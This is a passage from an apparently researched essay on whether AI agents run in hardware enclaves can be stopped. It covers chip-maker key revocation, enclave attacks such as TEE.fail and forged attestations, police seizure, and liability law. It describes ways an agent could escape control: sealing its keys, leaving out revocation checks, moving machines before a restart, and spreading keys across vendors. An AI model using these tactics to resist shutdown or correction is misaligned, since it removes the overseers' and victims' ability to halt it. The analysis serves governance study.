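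They may well be right about entry, but a chip maker can also withdraw trust from a machine's certificate, which is called key revocation. Other people should then refuse attestations that rely on that certificate. Revocation doesn't send the machine a command or interrupt any program, so its effect depends on who checks for it.

### What Intel certifies

Intel makes two kinds of enclave. SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a program, while TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protects a whole virtual machine. Both rely on the same root certificate.

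Every processor leaves the factory with secret keys burned into its circuits, and Intel's *Platform TCB* explains that nobody can change them later. Intel can update much of the rest, such as the microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. Each component that matters for security has a security version number. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, describes this number as a measure of "security worthiness". Intel can raise it when it fixes a flaw. The processor then won't load microcode with a lower number, so a host can't go back to the vulnerable version.

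Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.0* defines each certificate as covering one machine at "a specific TCB level", meaning one set of version numbers. To get a certificate, somebody sends Intel the machine's identifier and version numbers. Once the host has patched the machine and those numbers have risen, the machine needs a different certificate. Servers with several processors must also register with Intel, which then checks that the machine is genuine and not revoked.

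Suppose the example agent runs in a TDX enclave and asks the key-release service for its keys. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the service can check the signature and the program, and it can also require the machine's components to be at an acceptable version. To prevent somebody from replaying an old attestation, it can send a new random number and check that the number appears in the part of the attestation that the program fills in.

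The key-release service needs outside information to check the version, because a version number doesn't show whether anyone has since found a flaw in that version. Intel publishes signed lists that rate each level as up to date, out of date or revoked, with several ratings in between. For example, a fully patched machine may be rated "configuration needed" because its owner has left on hyper-threading, a feature that lets one processor core handle two tasks at once. Another rating warns of flaws that the enclave's programmer has to work around, but Intel says its data cannot show whether the programmer has done so. The service has to decide which ratings to accept.

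Intel publishes separate lists of individual certificates it has revoked. It can therefore withdraw trust from a single machine, or lower the trust status of every machine that runs a certain version.

### How long a TCB recovery takes

When Intel learns of a serious flaw in these components, it begins a TCB recovery. It releases a fix and publishes a new list in which unpatched machines are no longer up to date. Hosts install the fix and obtain new certificates, and verifiers download the new list and check machines against it.

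Intel can do only part of this itself. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* leaves the installation to hosts and lets verifiers follow their own policies. Verifiers can get the new list on the day Intel discloses the flaw only if they request the "early" version. The default version follows a year later.

| Recovery | New list available on request | New list becomes the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
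| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In early December 2026, a verifier that never changed the default setting would still be using the August 2025 ratings, so it would accept a TDX machine without the February 2026 fixes as up to date.

The wait used to be much shorter. Jethro Beekman of Fortanix, which sells security software for enclaves, writes in *Act now* (2025) that the lists in force at any one time were once at most six weeks apart. Intel kept an old list valid for up to six months after a recovery in March 2024, and for twelve months after the next one, that November. Intel says that a company enforcing a new list at once could lock out a large share of its own users, whose machines were still unpatched.

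Beekman points out that a dishonest host could exploit the overlap by giving a verifier the older, still-valid list, and so put off patching for a year without the verifier detecting it. Fortanix raised this in September 2024, and by April 2025 Intel was publishing signed serial numbers for its lists, so a verifier can now require a recent one. But somebody has to add that check to the verifier's software, which may be impossible if the maker of an irrevocable agent has also frozen the key-release service.

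Patching may also force an agent to restart. Intel's guidance is to shut down all SGX enclaves before raising the version number, even when the host can load new microcode into a running machine. Other fixes require a full reset of the machine. The host of an SGX agent must therefore interrupt the agent now and then or let the machine's rating decline. With TDX, some hosts can install updates while the virtual machines keep running.

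### AMD and NVIDIA

AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft internet standard, describes how the chip derives its signing key from a secret unique to that chip and from the patch levels of the host's components, so patching the machine changes the key. AMD's online service supplies a certificate for each combination of chip and patch levels, and AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the certificate's contents.

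The certificate records the patch levels as numbers, which IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* calls "essentially the reference values" for a verifier. Intel adds a rating to each set of numbers, but AMD seems to leave more of that judgement to the verifier. The verifier has to decide which patch level is too old, presumably using AMD's security bulletins.

AMD also allows a second kind of signing key, derived from a secret it shares with a cloud provider. Withdrawing trust from such a key would presumably affect many of that provider's machines at once, so it would be a poor way to target a single agent.

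An agent that runs its own model in secret needs one of NVIDIA's protected graphics chips as well as an enclave on the main processor. Researchers quoted in SecurityWeek describe Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines as the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's scheme. Such an agent therefore depends on both NVIDIA and the maker of the main processor, and verifiers may refuse it if either withdraws trust.

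### If the agent keeps running

If Intel revoked the certificates of the example agent's machine on the day the token fraud began, buyers would continue to lose $2,000 a day. The agent would already have its keys in memory. It could still sign payments with its wallet key, and the blockchain checks only that signature. The inference provider would keep answering as long as the agent paid, and X has never asked for an attestation.

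An agent's maker could program it to read Intel's lists and stop if its machine appeared on them. That would protect the wallet if somebody had broken the machine's security. But the maker has to build this in before launch, and a maker who wanted the agent to keep running no matter what would leave it out.

### If it restarts on the same machine

An enclave's memory disappears when the machine loses power or the host shuts the enclave down to patch it. The example agent then has to request its keys from the key-release service again. If the service has a current revocation list and follows it, the service refuses the request and the agent can't restart on that machine. This refusal is the closest thing to a kill switch, but somebody other than Intel decides when it takes effect. If the machine ran for 90 days after the revocation, buyers would lose another $180,000.

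The host could force a restart at any time, but it could also just leave the machine off. Revocation still adds to the host's power, because it keeps the agent from coming back if the host sells the machine or changes its mind.

The agent's money also becomes harder to reach. If the key-release service never gives out the keys again, the $250,000 stays in the wallet, where neither the agent nor its victims can use it.

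An agent can avoid asking for permission by sealing its keys, which means encrypting them so that only the same program on the same chip can read them. It can store the sealed keys on an ordinary disk and recover them after a restart without an outside service or a check against Intel's lists. The machine's owner may still be able to interfere. *Innovative Technology for Attestation and Sealing* (2013), which describes the original SGX design, mentions a value that the owner can change, and changing it changes every key available to software. The designers meant this for owners passing a machine on to someone else, but it would also make the agent's sealed keys unreadable.

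### If it moves to another machine

Sealed keys cannot be used on a different chip, so an agent that moves must get its keys from the key-release service again or have its old enclave pass them directly to the new one. Revoking the old machine does not affect the agent on the new machine if the new machine's own certificate is in good standing. Intel's lists cover machines and versions, but not the programs that run on them.

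A mobile agent could watch the public revocation lists for its own machine's certificate and move to another machine before the next restart. The example agent can't do this because it has no means of copying itself.

Unlike Intel, the key-release service can track an agent from machine to machine, because each key request identifies the program making it. The service could refuse that program on every machine, provided its rules allow somebody to add such a refusal. The table compares these measures for an agent that has no sealed copy of its keys and gets them from the service each time it starts.

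| What the agent does | Intel revokes the machine's certificates | Intel rates the machine's version out of date | The key-release service refuses the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Restarts on the same machine | It stays off if the service uses a current revocation list | It stays off until the host installs the patch, if the service insists on that | It stays off |
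| Starts on a new machine | No effect | No effect if the new machine has the patch | It stays off |

### If nobody checks, or they check an old list

The example agent deals almost entirely with people who never ask for its attestation. Its buyers respond to an advertisement on X, and few are likely to know what an enclave is. Only the key-release service checks the attestation, and it does so only when the agent starts.

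Some verifiers check for revocation against stored lists. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes a caching server that keeps certificates and revocation lists locally, so verifiers needn't contact Intel each time. If nobody refreshes the stored lists, a revoked machine still passes.

Verifiers can also lose access to new lists. In *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would close two older interfaces for fetching its data on 13 May 2026. Most companies can switch to the current interface with a software update. A key-release service that nobody can update would have to keep using its last list or refuse every machine, depending on its code.

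As a punishment, revocation would fall hardest on agents whose customers want proof, and these are probably not the worst agents. A depositor might rely on an attestation to show that the deployer can't withdraw the money. Once the machine's certificate is revoked, that depositor has good reason to leave, because somebody with a stolen key could forge the same proof. TEE_HEE_HE's followers would have lost their evidence that no human was writing the posts. An agent that sells worthless tokens to strangers would lose very little.

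Even careful customers could stop depending on Intel. In a master's thesis, Jackson proposes techniques to "emancipate" SGX from centralised control, one of which bases another form of attestation on sealing. An agent might create and seal a signing key while Intel still vouched for its machine. Customers who had checked the agent once could then recognise it by that key, whatever Intel published later.

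### What Intel and AMD have done so far

On 28 October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of machines with recent Intel and AMD server chips. The attack requires physical access and can expose the keys that sign attestations. To demonstrate it, the researchers built a bot that forged attestations with a genuine Intel key.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that its enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. But it also updated its revocation lists so that the bot's forgeries would fail, and asked verifiers to make sure their copies dated from after 9 November, twelve days after the publication. It warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would still accept the forgeries. If revoking the example agent's machine took as long, buyers would lose $24,000 before the new list appeared.

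Intel could act against this key because the researchers had made it public. A thief who extracted a key in the same way would keep quiet. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that somebody could take the key from a chip months or years before the chip is installed, for example before selling it second-hand. Elod also asks how a machine can regain trust after such a leak, which matters to any owner whose machine Intel revokes.

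AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for the attack, again because it was physical. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about another attack that needs access to the motherboard. But AMD does sometimes fix attacks that it considers out of scope. It released fixes for a third such attack in December 2025, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. With each fix AMD listed a "platform info bit", which presumably lets verifiers recognise patched machines.

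On 31 March 2026 a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies reported extracting a key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor, sold under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names. Intel (2026) explained that this key decrypts the SGX keys of individual devices, and that TDX was not affected. If the researcher is right, the leak could undermine attestations from every Gemini Lake chip.

Intel nevertheless responded mildly. It made what it called "informational changes" to the attestation data for the first affected model, adding a reference to a security advisory in which it gives guidance but rules out additional mitigations. These events show that Intel was willing to revoke one exposed key, but did not move straight to mass revocation after a reported leak affecting a whole chip family. Gemini Lake is a consumer product, so Intel might respond differently if a server chip were affected.

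Intel had more direct influence over its older attestation service, which used a system called EPID. Verifiers sent each attestation to Intel's server for a verdict, so Intel could stop these checks by closing the service, which it did in 2025. Under the newer system, verifiers download Intel's data and check attestations themselves, though Intel can still publish a warning.

### Who else would be affected

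Intel can single out a machine without knowing where it is. Every attestation leads back to a certificate for one machine, so an investigator who has the agent's attestation can tell Intel which certificate to revoke. Intel already invites reports of genuine keys that somebody is using maliciously.

A fraudulent agent may not fit that description. The example agent's attestation is true, since the published program is running in a sound enclave. If Intel revoked the machine because of the fraud, it would be withdrawing trust from a machine that works as designed, and other customers using that machine would lose their valid attestations too.

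Acting against a whole version or family would affect far more people. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology managers by the market research firm IDC, in which 18 per cent of organisations already used enclaves in production and 57 per cent were testing them. A chip maker is unlikely to disrupt all these customers over a fraud that takes $2,000 a day.

From mid-May until August 2025, a small mistake in Intel's early list meant that owners of certain machines needed a BIOS update to get the best rating, when loading new microcode should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel attributed this to an "implementation oversight". Verifiers that used the default list weren't affected, which is a point in favour of the year's delay, even though the delay also protects hosts that neglect their patches.

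A machine can also lose its good standing through age. Once a processor's servicing lifetime ends, Intel stops looking for flaws in it and states that the machine will not get a positive result from a verifier using the newest list. Before then, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. The example agent has enough money for nearly seven years, so servicing for its chip could end before the money runs out. A strict key-release service would then refuse the agent at its next restart, even though nobody had decided anything about the agent.

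Chip makers therefore have a good deal of influence over which machines stay trusted. They decide which attacks count, how long an old version remains acceptable by default and when a processor is too old. They have a commercial interest in keeping their customers, and the people an agent defrauds are usually not customers. Verifiers can set stricter or looser rules, using software that Intel supplies. This limits Intel's power, but it also lets Intel and the verifier blame each other when a machine stays trusted too long.

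### Could a government order a revocation?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and revoking one machine is a small technical step. Intel carried out a similar revocation in November 2025, but it presents this as its own response to published research, so it is not a precedent for a government order. Whether a court could lawfully order a revocation is a separate question.

Such an order would be hard to keep secret, because anyone can download the revocation list and see a new entry, though not the reason for it. The order might also have little effect, because the agent would keep running until its next restart, and a key-release service in another country could keep using an old list.

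Orders could also make the lists less useful for security. Verifiers follow the lists because they expect an entry to mean that a machine is unsafe. If they began to suspect that some machines were listed to punish lawful but unpopular agents, they would have a reason to ignore the lists, and those who did would miss warnings about stolen keys.

### Using several makers' chips

An agent's maker who worries about this influence could split the agent's keys into shares and store them on chips from different companies. The messaging app Signal already uses a similar method to help users recover their keys, with shares stored in several types of enclave. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to services that run for years, including cryptocurrency wallets.

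TeeDAO divides a secret key among a committee of enclaves. To tolerate t compromised members, the committee needs 3t + 1 in total. Any t + 1 members can use their shares to sign a payment together without assembling the key in one place, but t members learn nothing about the key. With seven members, t is 2, so a thief would have to break into three enclaves.

The committee monitors the chip makers' lists. When a new list shows that a member's version has been revoked, the others vote to remove that member and then refresh their shares, which makes any previously stolen share useless. If members can't get recent information about a machine, they may quarantine it. In a test with four TDX machines and 1,000 stored secrets, removing a member and redistributing the shares took about 2.4 seconds.

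A TeeDAO committee makes an agent less dependent on any one machine, but it also lets revocation take effect sooner. The example agent could ignore Intel's revocation lists until it restarted, whereas the committee acts on them while it is running. A developer who wanted the agent to resist the chip makers would have to remove that feature, and the committee would then keep members whose secrets somebody might already have stolen.

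The committees that Xu and colleagues tested also depended on a single company. Their committee of seven had two SGX machines, three TDX machines and two with CSV, a system from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. Intel makes both SGX and TDX. If it revoked all five of those machines, two would remain, and even the smallest committee that can tolerate a compromised member needs four.

The committee can have at most t members from any one company if it is to keep working when all of that company's machines drop out. Three companies could then supply at most 3t of the 3t + 1 members it needs, so the maker would have to find at least four companies.

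Xu and colleagues also assume that flaws in different makers' enclaves are unrelated. The TEE.fail attack is evidence against this. SecurityWeek reports that it works on both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The companies' decisions are less closely linked than their flaws. After TEE.fail, Intel revoked the exposed key, while AMD planned no mitigations. Companies in different countries also answer to different governments, so an American order to Intel would not by itself make Hygon revoke anything.

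## Does breaking an enclave bring an agent back under control?

TEE.fail, the attack that led Intel to revoke a key in November 2025, was one of at least seven attacks on enclaves that researchers published within about a year. Each gives whoever controls a machine the kind of access that its enclave is supposed to prevent. An agent in an enclave may still be irrevocable, even though such attacks could let somebody break in and take its keys.

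### What researchers broke

Three of the attacks are physical and use a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarised in a 2026 conference poster.

The other four attack AMD's SEV-SNP through software, so a host can carry them out without opening the machine. The German research centre CISPA found StackWarp. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Staleus* (2026) each describe the attack they are named after, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse.

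| Attack | Chips | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Access to the motherboard and a module costing under €50 | Protected memory, to read or change |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | A key that signs attestations |
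| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeons, and AMD SEV-SNP up to Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel attestation keys, and private keys from programs inside enclaves |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 with hyper-threading on | Control of the host's software | The whole virtual machine |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware | Protected memory, to read or change, and forged attestations |
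| Staleus (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Protected memory, to read or change |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan, the first chips with SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and firmware | The chip's root secret, and forged attestations |

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for such a physical attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in a report quoted by Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

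TEE.fail worked on an Intel machine with the highest trust rating. According to the Ritual essay, the researchers forged an attestation with nonsense where the program's identity should be, and Intel's checks still rated it fully up to date. They also ran work on an unprotected graphics chip while presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Their targets included dstack, Phala's software for running programs in enclaves, and BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy of BuilderNet and that the production system doesn't face the same risk.

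Intel and AMD responded to the physical attacks by pointing out that they had never promised to stop them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that the company that owns a cloud machine usually also runs the software that manages it. AMD's security model treats that software as untrusted but relies on the company to look after the hardware.

That is reasonable for a large data centre with armed guards and a reputation to protect, but much less so for a stranger on a decentralised compute market, who may keep the machine in a garage. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain projects nevertheless let anyone's machine join, wherever it is, if it passes attestation. A maker who puts an irrevocable agent on such a machine relies on a protection that neither chip maker offers.

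AMD can't dismiss software attacks by a host in the same way, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand them. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates against StackWarp. But AMD decided that BadFuse needed no action, because it depends on MilanLaunchy, an older attack that AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes as fixed in 2021.

This reply is unconvincing. In Shen and Qin's scenario, the host goes back to firmware from before the fix, then uses the stolen root secret to sign attestations that claim the newest version, so a verifier would see a fully patched machine. The safest response for a key-release service may be to refuse all chips of that generation.

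All four software attacks in the table target AMD, but this is weak evidence that Intel's enclaves are safer. Schlüter and colleagues set out to study both companies' designs but gave up on Intel's because the mechanism they wanted to examine was undocumented.

### What a break would mean for the example agent

The host can stop the example agent by cutting the power, without breaking the enclave. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction in their work on TeeDAO. A host that controls the machine but not the enclave can delay or withhold messages, while a host that also breaks the enclave gets the secrets inside.

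If the example agent runs on Intel's TDX, TEE.fail is the attack on the list that threatens it most. A host who succeeded with it could copy the wallet key and take the agent's $250,000. In demonstrations of this kind of theft, Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a program in an AMD enclave and the master key of Secret, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, from the enclave of one of its machines.

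The host has a strong incentive to break the enclave. The agent's $100 a day pays for inference as well as rent, so the host earns less than that, and the wallet is worth more than 2,500 days of rent. Leaving aside the risk of prison, spending $1,000 on equipment would pay off on average if the chance of success were better than 1 in 250. The agent may be safe for now because its host doesn't know what is running on the machine.

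Reading the enclave could also help investigators, who might learn from the agent's memory whether its maker, a stranger or the model's own mistake had led it to sell the worthless token.

Forging an attestation is more dangerous in one respect, because the forger doesn't have to be the agent's host. A forger with an attestation key from their own server can forge attestations for any program on any computer. The forger could falsely claim to be running the example agent's published program, and the key-release service would send them the agent's keys. In a similar attack, WireTap used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and obtain the secret from which the network's other keys derive.

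The agent is therefore only as safe as the least secure machine that its key-release service would accept. The service could reject any machine that isn't on a short approved list, but somebody would have to maintain the list. Intel can revoke a stolen attestation key, but only if it learns of the theft.

Anyone who obtained the keys could run altered code or a second copy of the agent. Both copies could draw on the same wallet and post from the same X account, and outsiders could not reliably tell them apart. A well-meaning intruder could write a version that stopped selling the token and refunded the buyers, but the original would keep selling until somebody stopped it, which would require the host's help.

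Splitting the key among several enclaves, as TeeDAO does, would make such a takeover harder.

### Does fragility make irrevocability an illusion?

A host with $1,000 of equipment might be able to stop the example agent, change it and take its funds. This suggests that its maker thought nobody could override the agent, when doing so was only expensive.

The weakness will also last. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can repair the memory encryption in chips already sold. The example agent can't move to a better chip and has enough money to run for nearly seven years. If its enclave had a 5 per cent chance of being broken each year, the chance of a break before the money ran out would be about 30 per cent.

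So the strong claim, that nobody can ever override such an agent, is false on current hardware. But the people who need to override it may not be able to. Whoever breaks in first gets that power, and a thief has advantages over a responder acting for the victims. The responder has to hear about the fraud, find the machine and get permission, whereas a thief needs no permission and, with a forged attestation, may not even need to find the machine. If ten equally fast parties could break in and only one acted for the victims, the victims would have a one in ten chance, and in practice their side would be slower than the others.

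A break may also go unnoticed. KU Leuven warns that somebody with access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff, can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. WireTap only reads data and remains invisible, according to a report quoted by Slashdot. An intruder could copy the example agent's wallet key today and wait until the balance was larger. Until then, the intruder would have the power to override the agent, and neither its deployer nor its customers would know.

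Hidden intruders also make it harder to assign blame. A valid signature from the agent's wallet would no longer show that the agent's program had made the payment. A deployer who had secretly built in a way to steal deposits could blame an unknown hacker, and a deployer who had really been hacked might struggle to prove it.

Stolen keys most weaken the public proof that an agent acts alone. TEE_HEE_HE's followers relied on an attestation to know that no human was writing the posts. That attestation proves very little if anyone with a stolen key can produce the same one for an ordinary program, even when the original enclave is intact. The Ritual essay reports that the TEE.fail researchers named the agent toolkit ElizaOS among the projects that lose their guarantees because they rely on a checking service that accepts forged attestations. Some of these projects have additional safeguards,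 such as restricting which machines may connect.

Depositors lose too. In the earlier example, somebody who deposited $1,000 with an agent that nobody could repair had an expected loss of $20, because the agent had a 2 per cent chance of failing. Add a 5 per cent chance that an intruder takes the money, and the expected loss rises to

$1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = $69

To avoid theft, the depositor accepted an agent without a repair key, and now faces both theft by a stranger and failures that the agent's maker can't repair.

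### If police seized the machine

A seized machine looks like the best opportunity to use such a break for the victims' benefit, because police would have physical access, legal authority and time. But switching it off to take it to a laboratory, as they might with an ordinary server, would erase the keys they wanted. They would then have to get the keys from the key-release service again, and a strict service would not release them if the authorities had already persuaded Intel to revoke the machine's certificate.

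Police may not need the key at first, because most of the agent's money is in a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze. If the agent pays its bills from the stablecoin and earns nothing, a freeze on day 40 would preserve $196,000, more than twice what buyers had lost by then. The stablecoin alone would cover their losses until day 95. From then until day 119, police would also need the $50,000 in ether to repay everyone in full. A freeze only holds the money in place, so victims would still depend on the issuer or a court to pay it out.

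Courts have allowed police to seize cryptocurrency when the police already have the key. In June 2021 the US Department of Justice used a seizure warrant to recover about $2.3 million in bitcoin from the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers. The FBI had the private key to the account but did not explain how it got the key. The case supports using a key to recover money, but leaves open whether a court would approve breaking an enclave to get one.

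A warrant for that would raise further problems. The machine might hold other customers' secrets, which the police would have no reason to read. Officers who forged an attestation to obtain the keys would be deceiving the key-release service, which might be in another country and have done nothing wrong. A defendant could later argue that the police, or an earlier intruder, had altered the agent's memory. At a minimum, the warrant would need to specify which secrets officers could take and where the money should go, and officers would need to record everything they did.

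The published attacks show that breaking an enclave is possible and cheap. But Shen and Qin, like the TEE.fail team, worked on machines they controlled, where they could prepare carefully and try again after a failure. Police with only one live machine and a wallet they couldn't risk losing would be in a much weaker position.

The Ritual essay argues that a government would more likely put legal pressure on the cloud company or the chip maker than attach equipment to a server. It suggests that a national security letter, a secret demand for records, could force a chip maker to disclose a machine's keys. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The essay acknowledges that it is speculating about whether Intel and AMD keep such keys. A demand for records also probably wouldn't cover them.

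The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on enclaves at Google, as saying that the technology is meant to make forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive". On that view, enclaves were always meant to increase the effort needed for access, and the attacks of 2025 reduced that effort considerably for anyone who already had the machine.

### Breaking in is different from governing

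To govern an agent, people need to know who may override it, under what conditions, who answers for mistakes, and when someone has used the power. A flaw in a processor's memory encryption doesn't establish any of these things. Police with a warrant could meet some of these conditions, but a technician at the hosting company could use the same flaw.

Defences against break-ins may do more to make agents governable than the break-ins themselves. Since TEE.fail, several projects have begun to require evidence that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only machines they have approved. The Ritual essay found that every network that published a response either already had a restriction of this kind or added one.

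The maker of an irrevocable agent therefore has a difficult choice about where to run it. A court may struggle to find a stranger's machine, but the stranger can break into it. A large cloud company's machine is much safer from thieves, but a court can find the company, which can switch the machine off when ordered to. Without breaking the enclave, the company could stop the agent but couldn't correct its program or refund the buyers.

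Sui's validators followed published rules when they recovered the money stolen from Cetus, and known organisations took charge of the recovered funds. By contrast, an intruder with the example agent's key could empty its wallet without asking anyone, and the blockchain would record the payment as the agent's own.

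## Whom can a victim sue when no operator can be found?

Suppose somebody paid the example agent $1,000 for its worthless token and wants the money back. There is no operator to sue, and the buyer can't sue the agent either. AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A court can't order software to pay damages, so it has to attribute the transaction to a person or company, such as a user, developer or platform operator.

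The buyer has six kinds of defendant to consider. The table gives the most plausible claim against each under American law.

| Defendant | Claim | What the buyer must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who released the agent | Fraud or negligence | The deployer knew the token was worthless, or released the agent carelessly | Identifying the deployer; for negligence, the buyer lost only money |
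| Authors of its open-source code | Negligence | They owed the buyer a duty of care and broke it | They neither launched the agent nor dealt with the buyer |
| The model provider | Aiding fraud | It knew about this fraud and gave substantial help | It may not have known |
| The host | Aiding fraud | It knew about this fraud and gave substantial help | It can't see inside the enclave |
| The key-release service | Negligence | It owed the buyer a duty to refuse the agent its keys | It promised only to check which program was running |
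| Holders of the agent's token | Liability as partners | They ran a business together for profit | Most of them only bought a token |

### The person who released it

If somebody identifies the deployer, fraud is the natural claim. The buyer has to prove that the deployer was responsible for a false statement, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant people to rely on it. A deployer who told the agent to sell a worthless token should lose. But if the sales began with the model's own mistake or an instruction planted by a stranger, the deployer may not have known that the agent was telling buyers anything false. Proving that the agent itself meant to deceive them would be no easier, because it is doubtful that a language model has intentions in the legal sense.

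The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this difficulty in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that AI programs lack intentions, and warn that if liability depends on intention, people may escape it by acting through AI. They propose holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use a program to objective standards instead. A court can presume that those people and companies intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, ask whether they took reasonable care, or hold them liable without fault. For the example agent, a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have released that program with that goal and no way to halt it.

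Negligence law already applies much the same test. The buyer has to show that the deployer owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the loss. The missing off switch is probably the best evidence of carelessness, since a key that could halt the agent without moving its money would have cost little to add and left depositors almost as safe from theft.

The harder problem is that the buyer has lost only money. American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. They make exceptions, for instance by holding professionals liable for false information they give to people they know will rely on it, but a deployer who never dealt with the buyers doesn't easily fit these exceptions.

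The same limit defeats some more colourful theories. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully the owner kept it, and so is anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity such as blasting. An AI agent that nobody can control does seem comparable. But the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law many courts follow, limits both rules to physical harm. They might cover an agent that interfered with a water plant, though not one that sells tokens. (A deployer might add that the agent no longer belongs to anyone. A judge may well doubt that somebody who releases a tiger deserves better treatment than somebody whose tiger escapes.)

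Product liability also mainly compensates for injuries and damaged property. Qu and colleagues report that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers, filed after a teenager's suicide. That ruling may help people injured by AI systems, but it does little for someone who lost money on a bad token.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't create a new claim, so a victim still needs a valid one, such as negligence. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person was at fault.

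If the model made a mistake, the deployer can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted alone. The deployer can still argue that a stranger planted an instruction, but would have trouble supporting that defence because the evidence is in the agent's sealed memory. The buyer lacks the same evidence when trying to prove how the deployer's carelessness led to the sales.

### Two prosecutions over code that nobody can change

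No reported judgment deals with an irrevocable agent. The nearest cases are the prosecutions of two developers of Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't link a withdrawal to its deposit. Both developers argued that they could not have stopped criminals from using contracts that nobody can alter.

A Dutch court rejected this argument in May 2024 and sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the Dutch courts' summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), the judges held the founders completely responsible for how the tool worked. They reasoned that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he "should have built it in".

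The judges also relied on what Pertsev knew. He had taken part in chat groups that discussed thefts, had told victims and investigators that he could do nothing for them, and had kept developing the tool until his arrest. They concluded that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the deposits included stolen ether, according to a translation quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*.

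Pertsev has appealed. A legal commentary excerpted in BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* objects that the judgment doesn't adequately establish what he did and what he knew at the time. His lawyer asks whether somebody who can't change a program should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), a post by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him. In mid-2026 the appeal court had not set a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for a hearing in 2027.

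The appeal may depend partly on the project's website, which the developers could change even though they could not change the contracts. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* reports one spectator's account of a preparatory hearing. Prosecutors had said that most transactions went through the website, but the defence replied that this claim rested on 123 records collected by a single intermediary in a week. Even if the prosecutors are right, users could have bypassed the website.

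In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm on 6 August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* emphasises that he knew about the criminal money, promoted the service, paid for its infrastructure, and together with his co-founders took more than $12 million in profit.

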